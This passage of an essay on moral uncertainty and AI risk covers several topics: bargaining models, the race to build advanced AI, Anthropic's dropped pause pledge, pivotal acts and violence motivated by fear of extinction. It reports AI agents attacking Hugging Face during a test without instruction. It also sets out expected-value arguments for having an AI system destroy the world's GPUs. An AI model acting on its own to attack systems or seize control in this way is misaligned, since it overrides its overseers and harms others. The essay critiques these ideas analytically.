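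A 60 per cent chance of racing in secret is also a strange compromise, but the model counts a lottery as one if its average score is good enough by each theory. In the case with scores of 10, 1 and 5, it selects a coin flip between the two extremes, which averages 5.5 for each theory, over the option worth 5 to both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that people who want to divide a donation between two charities are seldom just as happy to let a coin toss decide which one gets the whole sum. Partly for this reason, they tentatively conclude that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is better overall, although bargaining is somewhat less prone to fanaticism.

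### Trading one issue for another

Compromise between moral theories is easier when they prioritise different things. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to reduce extinction risk or to help local homeless people. Utilitarianism slightly favours the killing but gives much more weight to reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless but gives much more weight to not killing. If she bargains over both decisions together, she kills nobody and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 out of 10 on both theories. If she bargains over each decision separately, the model's solution is to toss a fair coin for each, including whether to kill.

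This is a serious weakness, because nothing determines how many decisions belong in one bargain. Newberry and Ord's parliament has the same problem. Delegates can't trade votes if each issue comes up separately, but nobody could work out the result of a single negotiation over a lifetime of choices.

People with different values can make the same kind of exchange, which philosophers call moral trade. One example is the two friends with opposing donations in Toby Ord's interview with 80,000 Hours.

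Suppose the company head has no moral doubts and values secrecy at 10 points and a new data centre at 30. People living near the site, on their own scale, value open development at 60 and keeping the data centre away at 15. If she agrees to develop openly and they drop their objection, she gains 20 points and they gain 45. Neither side has to doubt its own values or compare its scale with the other's.

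Such a trade needs trust, since the residents can't easily check that there is no secret project. It also protects only those who have something to offer. People in other countries would share the danger if the technology went wrong, but they have no planning objection that they could offer to withdraw.

### Rethink Priorities' tool

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets donors try several of these methods. A user fills a parliament with worldviews, each with settings for whose welfare matters, how much future people count, whether preventing bad things matters more than creating good ones, what makes an outcome valuable, and how much risk is acceptable. The tool combines these settings with the features of 19 hypothetical projects to estimate how strongly each worldview supports each project. The user then picks a method for dividing the money.

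Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey to build a moral parliament representing effective altruists, with utilitarians of various kinds holding about two-thirds of the seats. The parliament had to divide money among nine projects on global health, animals and catastrophic risks, including one on AI. Following the most popular worldview strongly favoured the catastrophic risk projects. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness split the money between AI and shrimp welfare. Ranked-choice voting gave it all to shrimp welfare, while approval voting and Nash bargaining spread it widely. With the same delegates, AI's share therefore ranged from large to zero, depending on the method.

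The results also depend on factual guesses. The Cassandra Fund, one of the projects, warns the public about existential threats in the hope of getting safety laws passed. It does poorly at the default settings in a parliament that represents all worldviews equally. If its assumed benefits are ten times larger, both expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favour it, but approval voting still doesn't. Changing the units of a whole theory doesn't affect Nash bargaining, but this change makes one project better relative to the others, and any method of handling moral doubt should take that into account.

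Rethink Priorities acknowledges that deontologists may not fit the tool well, because they often care about which acts are permissible rather than how valuable the results are. A project that involves deceit can score low under a Kantian worldview, but a low score doesn't rule the project out.

Compromise is also unusually easy when money is being divided. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss the attractive option of giving each charity a share equal to one's credence in the theories that recommend it, and note that large philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly this way. The head of an AI company can split her donations 60–30–10, but she can't split a decision about whether to keep a race secret from regulators in the same way.

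### Seats, vetoes and deadlock

Whoever chooses the theories can often choose the result. If the company head leaves out the constraint-based theory and raises the other credences in proportion, secrecy has an expected choiceworthiness of about 83 and openness about 78. A moral parliament has the same problem, because a zealot who gives constraints no credence gives them no delegates to object on their behalf, however fair the parliament's rules are.

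In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss a related criticism from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, who denies that a false moral belief excuses wrongdoing. They agree that certainty alone excuses nobody. Susan deserves credit for splitting the drug because she has considered the relevant facts and moral views as well as she can. By that standard, a zealot who has never seriously considered why people object to fraud can't defend committing it by pointing to her credences.

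Adding theories can cause deadlock. Suppose the company head gives a credence of one in a thousand to a theory on which every kind of advanced AI development scores below zero. If the disagreement point is building nothing, the Nash model rules out both secrecy and openness, so the company builds nothing. A theory she almost entirely rejects has again determined the decision, this time through a veto instead of a large number. Under proportional-chances voting, the same theory's delegates would have about one vote in a thousand, and the other delegates would lose little by ignoring them.

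Voting can produce cyclic preferences. If three equally credible theories rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A person who followed these votes one at a time could switch from A to C, then to B, then back to A. Newberry and Ord consider this a major defect, but one that is almost unavoidable if fanaticism is to be avoided.

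Someone could also be unsure which of these methods to use, and then unsure how to decide between them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord sketch a rule for this: whenever she is in doubt at one level, she moves up to the next, until she reaches a principle she isn't uncertain about and follows it. Most people would soon reach one, though it might be a principle they had never questioned.

The most serious objection to these models is that they assume moderation instead of deriving it. In the company example, openness has the higher expected choiceworthiness because the utilitarian theory scores it at 90. If that score were below about 66, secrecy would rank higher even without any change of scale. Whether 90 is realistic depends on how much openness would slow the company down and what a rival would do in the meantime, neither of which can be determined from uncertainty about moral theories.

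Nash bargaining with a disagreement point of zero still picks openness when the utilitarian score is 50, because the model excludes any option that is worse than building nothing under any one theory. Someone who doubts that constraints exist has no obvious reason to accept a rule that gives every theory this veto. She might accept it because she thinks nobody should impose serious harm on others without their agreement, but then she already believes in something very like a side constraint.

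## Racing to build advanced AI first

Many people who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone have gone to work building it. They usually argue along these lines:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whether or not we do.
2. We would build it more safely than they would.
3. Being at the frontier, among the developers of the most capable systems, lets us influence how everyone else builds them.
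4. Total risk is therefore lower if we join.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made this argument openly in the document that sets out the values it wants Claude to have. It calls its position "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who focus on safety to be at the frontier. Unlike the argument for funding AI safety by fraud, this one doesn't require anyone to lie or steal, and it may be right. But the people who make it often stand to gain money and influence from acting on it.

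### When joining lowers the risk

Suppose a rival's AI would cause a catastrophe with probability r_them, and ours with probability r_us. If we stay out, the risk is r_them. If we join, we have a probability q of displacing the rival, but faster competition adds d to the risk. The total becomes:

q × r_us + (1 − q) × r_them + d

This is lower than r_them only if:

q(r_them − r_us) > d

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.25, r_them is 20 per cent and r_us is 10 per cent. Joining then cuts the risk from 20 to 17.5 per cent, before counting the effect of competition. If competition adds more than 2.5 percentage points, we should stay out. Nobody has measured any of these quantities.

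The size of the stakes doesn't affect whether to join the race, because it multiplies both sides of the inequality, as in the fraud calculation. So the claim that the stakes are too high to leave the work to others is not, by itself, a reason to join.

The value of joining also depends on whom we displace. If we mainly draw staff and customers away from a fairly careful rival with a risk of 12 per cent, the benefit falls from 2.5 points to 0.5. But if our example lowers the rival's risk by 2 points whenever the rival still wins, that adds 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points to the original 2.5, so joining is worthwhile as long as d is below 4 points.

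### Testing the premises

Even if somebody is bound to build advanced AI, the company making this argument may affect when it happens. In the United States, the feared rival is often China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely, for example by training on American models' output or adopting methods that Americans have already shown to work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The article concludes that restricting American developers' computing power or methods would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. That is more reassuring for a government, which can slow every American company at once, than for a single company with American rivals close behind it.

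Several groups of founders have believed they would be safer than the existing developers. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to dominate the technology, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start their own company. Each group may have had a good case, but each added another company to the race. Founders who compare themselves with existing developers also have to consider how careful their company will be when it has investors to satisfy and a rival about to launch, not just how careful they intend to be at the start.

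In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in which they had not been told to do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This makes it hard to claim confidently that Anthropic poses half the risk its rivals do, though it doesn't show that Anthropic is as dangerous as they are.

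The premise about influence has better evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within a few months of Anthropic publishing its own in 2023. Anthropic (2026) notes that governments in California, New York and the European Union have started to require such frameworks, but admits that its policy did not produce the agreement about risks it had hoped for and that governments have acted slowly.

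Amodei calls this kind of influence a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into both the race to the top and the race to build advanced AI. He considers this a bad deal because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate and a company could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that it could, but thinks the effect would be weaker.

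### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking fewer precautions improves a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, differences in capability affect who wins much more than differences in safety level do.

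A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all the teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it εse/μ. It also costs the team ε/n, because the team might have won anyway and is now more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the cost are equal when:

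s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. The table shows the risk of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

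More enmity always makes disaster more likely. More teams usually do too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

More surprisingly, information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When every team's capability is public, the leader also takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. At an enmity of 1, for example, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. This result concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it is not a reason to stop outsiders from inspecting a company's safety practices.

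Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring kinds of AI where skimping on safety brings little advantage. Their model can't test the claim that one company is safer than another, since the teams differ only in capability. But in the model, the arrival of another team can lead the existing ones to cut their precautions, which is part of what d measures.

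In the model, a team's opinion of its rivals also strongly affects how much risk it takes. Teams that didn't mind who succeeded would all choose full safety. Amodei thinks that democracies must not allow authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He may be right, but in the model that belief counts as enmity, which leads teams to take more risks.

A later paper, *To Regulate or Not* (2020) by The Anh Han and colleagues, models a population of competitors over time. When teams can win the race quickly, those that ignore safety win, which harms society. But the paper finds that individual and social interests conflict only at some levels of risk, so regulating every race in the same way could do harm.

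### Whether it is a race at all

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that people often wrongly call AI development an arms race. In a 2023 article for *Time*, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone might get across by walking carefully, but if anyone sprints, the ice may break under all of them. An ordinary arms race rewards the faster side, but in this situation speed can be bad even for the person who gets ahead.

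Suppose two developers, us and a rival, can each be careful or rush. The risk of a disaster that kills everyone is 5 per cent if both are careful, 20 per cent if one rushes and 35 per cent if both do. A developer who rushes always beats one who is careful. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. We value our own safe success at 1. The table shows our expected value when we value the rival's safe success at 0.8 and at 0.2.

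| | Rival's success worth 0.8 | Rival's success worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Only we rush | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Only the rival rushes | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Both rush | 0.59 | 0.39 |

Whatever the rival does, we should be careful if its success is worth 0.8 to us and rush if it is worth 0.2. If the rival also values our success at 0.2 and reasons the same way, both of us will rush and end up worse off than if both had been careful. The risks are the same in both cases, and only the value placed on the other side's success differs. Someone who says that competition forces her to rush is therefore also making a claim about how bad it would be for the rival to succeed, and she should have to defend that claim.

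Developers can also start a race by mistake. If each thinks the other values winning more than safety, both may rush even though both would rather go slowly.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Because the pledge named a condition under which the company would stop, it supported the premise that Anthropic would be safer than its rivals.

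Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as more flexible. The AI policy publication Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

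Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a pause would backfire depends on how likely it is to make the company lose its lead. Suppose a leading company's AI carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a pause would cut that to 5 per cent, and the rival's AI carries a 20 per cent risk. If the pause has a 60 per cent chance of letting the rival win, the total risk rises to 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 14 per cent. If that chance is 20 per cent, the total risk falls to 8 per cent. On these invented numbers, the company should pause if the rival's chance of winning as a result is below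 one in three. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore sound for a long pause with a rival close behind, but it doesn't justify ruling out every unilateral pause.

Anthropic said it also changed the policy because tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and because a single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable governments. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some firm commitments with published safety goals and requires regular risk reports, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

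*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's defence of the change, says its author had hoped voluntary practices would become a minimum standard for regulation if political support was strong. If support was weak, those practices might be the best anyone could get. Its readers disagreed online about whether the original promise was meant to hold if competitors didn't pause. One noted that an early explanation promised delays "if needed", and thought it strange to read that as excluding cases where competitors carried on.

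A sophisticated consequentialist can change a rule for good reasons, and Anthropic deserves some credit for changing this one openly, before it expected to need the strongest safeguards. But the change removed a limit that would have applied exactly when competition made the company want to continue. Outsiders who relied on the pledge as evidence that Anthropic was safer should now be less sure of that. Those who feel the company broke a promise to them have a separate complaint about candour.

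### Calls to slow down together

If each company would slow down only if the others did, they need a way to slow down together. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. One version lists 1,171 signatories, including Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter acknowledges that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

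Amodei went further on 12 September. He had thought that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access regardless of what its rivals did.

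OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads a competing developer, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that others, including the technology investor David Sacks, questioned Amodei's motives. Altman disagreed with Amodei about whether companies needed to wait for an exemption from competition law before starting work on shared safety measures.

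In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A company's commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to write and enforce the rules, though it doesn't make the company's proposal wrong.

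In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying no security incident had prompted the delay. The company also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on making the next one more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

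UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Anthropic had sold $81.3 billion of shares in a public offering less than two weeks earlier.

The six-week delay shows that a leading company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals. It used up about a fifth of the American lead over China, as estimated by ChinaTalk. It doesn't show that a company could stop for a year without falling behind, or that its rivals will also delay. They all praised pacing in September, but praising it is much easier than doing it.

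thezvi also reports that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. If that is right, outsiders will find it harder to check whether anyone is slowing down.

### Working at a frontier developer

A person deciding whether to work at an AI company faces a smaller version of the same choice. In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, explained why he was joining Anthropic to help shape Claude's character. He thought the technology AI companies were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic was also subject to competitive pressure. He took the job because he thought this work might matter a great deal and that he could do it well.

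The choice to work at Anthropic doesn't depend on whether the company should exist. A person can regret that it exists and still reduce the danger by working there, just as a safety inspector can work at a factory she would have voted against building. But an employee's presence may also make the company look more responsible than it is, and their salary and shares may make it harder for them to notice when they should leave.

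80,000 Hours advises against careers that do serious direct harm in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. It treats jobs at leading AI companies as a difficult case, because some may be among the best ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe while others may increase it. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, a longtime member of the online community around AI risk, argued that 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI's listings from its job board because he thought the company had shown itself to be untrustworthy.

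People often defend taking a job that speeds up AI by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. But if being replaceable removes most of the harm they can be blamed for, it also removes most of the good that a replaceable safety researcher can take credit for. Both should compare what they would do in the job with what the next candidate would do, and also ask whether the job itself is wrong. Someone whose job would require her to mislead regulators can't excuse it by saying that her replacement would mislead them too.

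Two former Anthropic employees reached a different conclusion from Carlsmith's. In *From AI race to AI brakes*, Sharma (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a scientist at the company, resigned in September 2026, warning that it and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Jon Benton, who had left shortly before, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Their resignations don't settle whether others should stay, since those who stay may have better opportunities to help, or may have stronger reasons to convince themselves that they do.

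### What would make the company stop

A company can make either a considered bet or a naive one from the same numbers. If it has thought its bet through, it should be able to say in advance what evidence would make it slow down, stop or leave the frontier, and let someone else judge whether that evidence has appeared.

Suppose a company joins when q is 0.25, r_them is 20 per cent, r_us is 10 per cent and d is 1 percentage point. Joining lowers the total risk by 1.5 points. A few years later, its rivals have copied its safeguards, which cuts their risk to 13 per cent. After failures of its own, the company has raised its estimate of its own risk to 11 per cent. The expected benefit of displacing a rival is now half a point, less than the 1-point harm from competition, in large part because the company made its rivals safer.

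If an AI company stopped developing advanced AI, its discoveries would remain and some of its staff would join its rivals. The company therefore has to compare the risk if it continues with the risk if it stops now, rather than with the risk in a world where it never existed. It could also stay in business a little behind the frontier, where it would have less influence but put less pressure on other developers to race.

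Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to find out in time, or why he would then stop. The objection is fair, because the people who would have to change their minds have the most to lose by doing so. Even Anthropic's older, more specific pledge relied on thresholds that the company found difficult to measure.

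Anthropic has said it will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. That is a real checkpoint, but the company will judge the result itself. Amodei's proposed law would let a regulator block training if a model's safeguards were too weak for its capabilities. Until such a law exists, Anthropic could publish which results would lead it to extend the delay, and ask its embedded evaluators to report publicly on whether those results occurred.

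## Acting alone and using force to prevent catastrophe

A developer that built powerful AI first could try to stop everyone else from building a dangerous version. People who write about AI risk call this a pivotal act, a single large action that would end the danger from uncontrolled AI development. The usual example is having an AI system destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI systems. That would break the law almost everywhere and might start a war, but someone who expects extinction otherwise can easily calculate that it has a higher expected value than doing nothing.

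### The argument for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for such action in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Suppose a careful developer builds a very capable AI system and keeps it under control. Other developers still have chips and know roughly how to build one, and Yudkowsky expected one of them to destroy the world within about a year. He argued that an AI system too weak to be dangerous couldn't stop them, because if a mild action were enough, people could take it now, without waiting for AI. He concluded that "there are no pivotal weak acts", so anything that would work requires a system powerful enough to be dangerous. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch partly endorses and partly disputes the essay in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022).

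Whether to attempt a pivotal act depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is without one. Suppose that probability is D, and that an attempt has a probability s of removing the danger, a probability b of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise changes nothing. The risk after an attempt is:

b + (1 − s − b) × D

This is lower than D only if b/s is less than D/(1 − D). Someone who puts D at 90 per cent should accept an attempt that is up to nine times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one. If s is 10 per cent and b is 30 per cent, the attempt cuts her estimate of the risk from 90 to 84 per cent. For someone who puts D at 20 per cent, it raises the estimate to 42 per cent. Two people could therefore agree about the attempt's likely effects and still disagree about whether to make it.

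A commenter on Critch's post defended pivotal acts, denying that they are desperate gambles and comparing them to a specific key that opens a specific lock. He preferred gentler examples, such as running fast digital copies of the best human thinkers to monitor AI projects and intervene before anything dangerous happened. Such an act would have a lower b, but it would still rely on one group's judgement about when to intervene in other people's work.

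### Critch's objections

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no safe, weak action would be enough, but he concludes that nobody should attempt the whole change alone. He objects mainly to the intention, which can do harm long before anyone acts on it. If a laboratory plans to destroy everyone else's chips, its rivals will fear that it may destroy the world by mistake, and they will hurry to build powerful AI first. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race also take more risks the more they dread a rival's success. The plan may also alarm governments, since it involves violating their borders.

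The laboratory would also need staff willing to violate other companies' property rights and other countries' laws. Critch points out that the chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might steal the AI system and use it to pursue their own idea of the greater good. The laboratory's judgement would probably get worse, because the people most likely to notice a mistake in the case for acting are those who object to such plans, and they would leave or never apply. Whoever decided that it was time to act would also be subject to the unilateralist's curse.

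These effects can outweigh the benefit even for a pessimist. Suppose she puts D at 90 per cent, her laboratory has only a one in five chance of ever being able to act, and fear of its plan leads rivals to take risks that raise D to 92 per cent. With the same s and b as before, the overall risk is 0.2 × 85.2 + 0.8 × 92, or 90.6 per cent, which is higher than the 90 per cent she would have faced without the plan.

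Critch proposes that many institutions bring about the change together, which he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which computer networks become much more secure and a network of devices can shut down equipment that appears to be running out-of-control AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built part of it within their own jurisdictions. Critch argues that attempting the process would be safer and more practical, because the change would happen piece by piece and alarm fewer people, though he does not claim that it would succeed.

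### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that the immune system sounded less frightening only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he chose the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are.

He is right that a coercive system can still do harm when many institutions share it, since a dozen governments can oppress people together. But his questions are about the outcome, and Critch's main objection is about how other people react when a single laboratory plans to impose an outcome. States that negotiate openly can limit the system, inspect each other and withdraw their consent, but they can't do any of this when a laboratory acts in secret.

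The defender who compared pivotal acts to keys made a different objection, that "safer" can mean two things: a plan may be less likely to cause a disaster but more likely to be followed by one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators restricted tests, which avoided harm from faulty tests but let the virus spread undetected. Similarly, a careful laboratory that gave up on pivotal acts might do no damage itself, but a careless one might then destroy the world. This is a good reason to keep studying drastic options, but a laboratory can study them without hiring people to carry one out.

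By 2026 Yudkowsky was himself arguing for something close to a pivotal process. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* calls for an international treaty that would keep all the chips used for the largest AI systems in a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

### The removal of Sam Altman

People sometimes cite OpenAI's board as an example of believers in AI risk who took drastic action. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, almost without warning. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism, and two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement.

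The directors gave a different reason, announcing that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He also said the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

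The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the board's decision to remove Altman for OpenAI, attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the board had acted within its authority but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Any company's board has an ordinary reason to replace a chief executive if it can't rely on what he tells it.

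The best evidence for Khosla's view is a remark that Sutskever attributed to Toner. When executives warned during the crisis that OpenAI might collapse, she replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. The remark suggests that she put humanity's interests above the company's survival, but OpenAI's charter required its directors to do that. She also made the remark after the board had removed Altman, so it is weak evidence of why they did it. The directors have not publicly described any calculation of extinction risk. They were concerned partly about safety, which they thought they couldn't oversee without accurate information, but there is little evidence that expected-value reasoning drove their decision.

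The episode is more useful as evidence about acting abruptly. According to WilmerHale, the board did not expect its decision to destabilize the company, and it did not warn important outsiders or give Altman a chance to respond. It had the legal power to remove him but lost control within days because it had not found out how employees and investors would react. A laboratory attempting a pivotal act would have to predict how armies would react, and it might not be able to reverse a mistake, as the board could.

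### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an exterior gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. He faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder (Courthouse News, *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. He also faces up to 10 years on a federal charge over an unregistered firearm and up to 20 years on another for property damage by explosives (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026).

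Authorities say the suspect's writings warned of "impending extinction" from AI, and that he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives. An FBI official called the attack planned and targeted. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime, at best", and said he is autistic and had been in a mental health crisis (WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026)). His parents said he had recently begun having mental health problems and had never harmed anyone.

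Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. In June, San Francisco police were investigating whether anyone had helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). On 8 July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which allows some defendants to receive treatment instead of a trial. Ward said that Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time, but that the defence wasn't seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

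PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI, condemned the attack and described its contact with the suspect in *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). He had joined its public forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they considered ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended none of its events. In one message, from December 2025, he wrote "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", according to Fortune (2026).

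Stop AI, a separate protest group, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting after being told it would. The group restated its commitment to nonviolence and said it had removed its co-founders the year before after "provocative statements regarding violence" (Clare Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also condemned the attack.

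None of this establishes why the attack happened. If prosecutors are right about who did it, fear of extinction was probably part of the reason, but acute psychosis can turn almost any fear into a reason for violence. No public evidence suggests that the accused man compared expected values. A Stop AI co-founder is a clearer example of that reasoning. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that he abandoned nonviolence and said almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to kill every living thing on earth.

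### From belief in extinction to violence

After the attack, critics accused the AI safety movement of having invited it. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* accepts that its leaders were sincere in condemning the violence, but argues that their beliefs set "no logical ceiling on justified action". In its view, a consistent utilitarian who gives extinction even a modest probability must consider extreme measures once petitions and lobbying have failed. (The article also counts a second incident near the house that weekend as an attack on Altman. OpenAI said that it had nothing to do with him.)

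Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. AI will probably kill everyone unless someone stops it.
2. People ought to do whatever has the best expected outcome.
3. Violence would make extinction less likely.
4. No peaceful course would do as well.
5. The people considering violence can judge all this reliably.

Someone can accept the first premise and reject the second. Expecting an epidemic to kill millions doesn't make a doctor a utilitarian, and the same is true of an AI researcher who expects extinction. Anyone who accepts a side constraint against attacking people already has an answer to The Dossier. Even a threshold view would forbid an attack that would almost certainly prevent nothing.

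Utilitarians have to rely on the other premises. Yudkowsky disputes the claim that violence would work. He argues that if one company closed, others would buy its chips, and if one researcher died, somebody else would make the same discovery a few months later. In his view, closing 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than prevent 5 per cent of the deaths. He compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which won't help however desperate the parent is.

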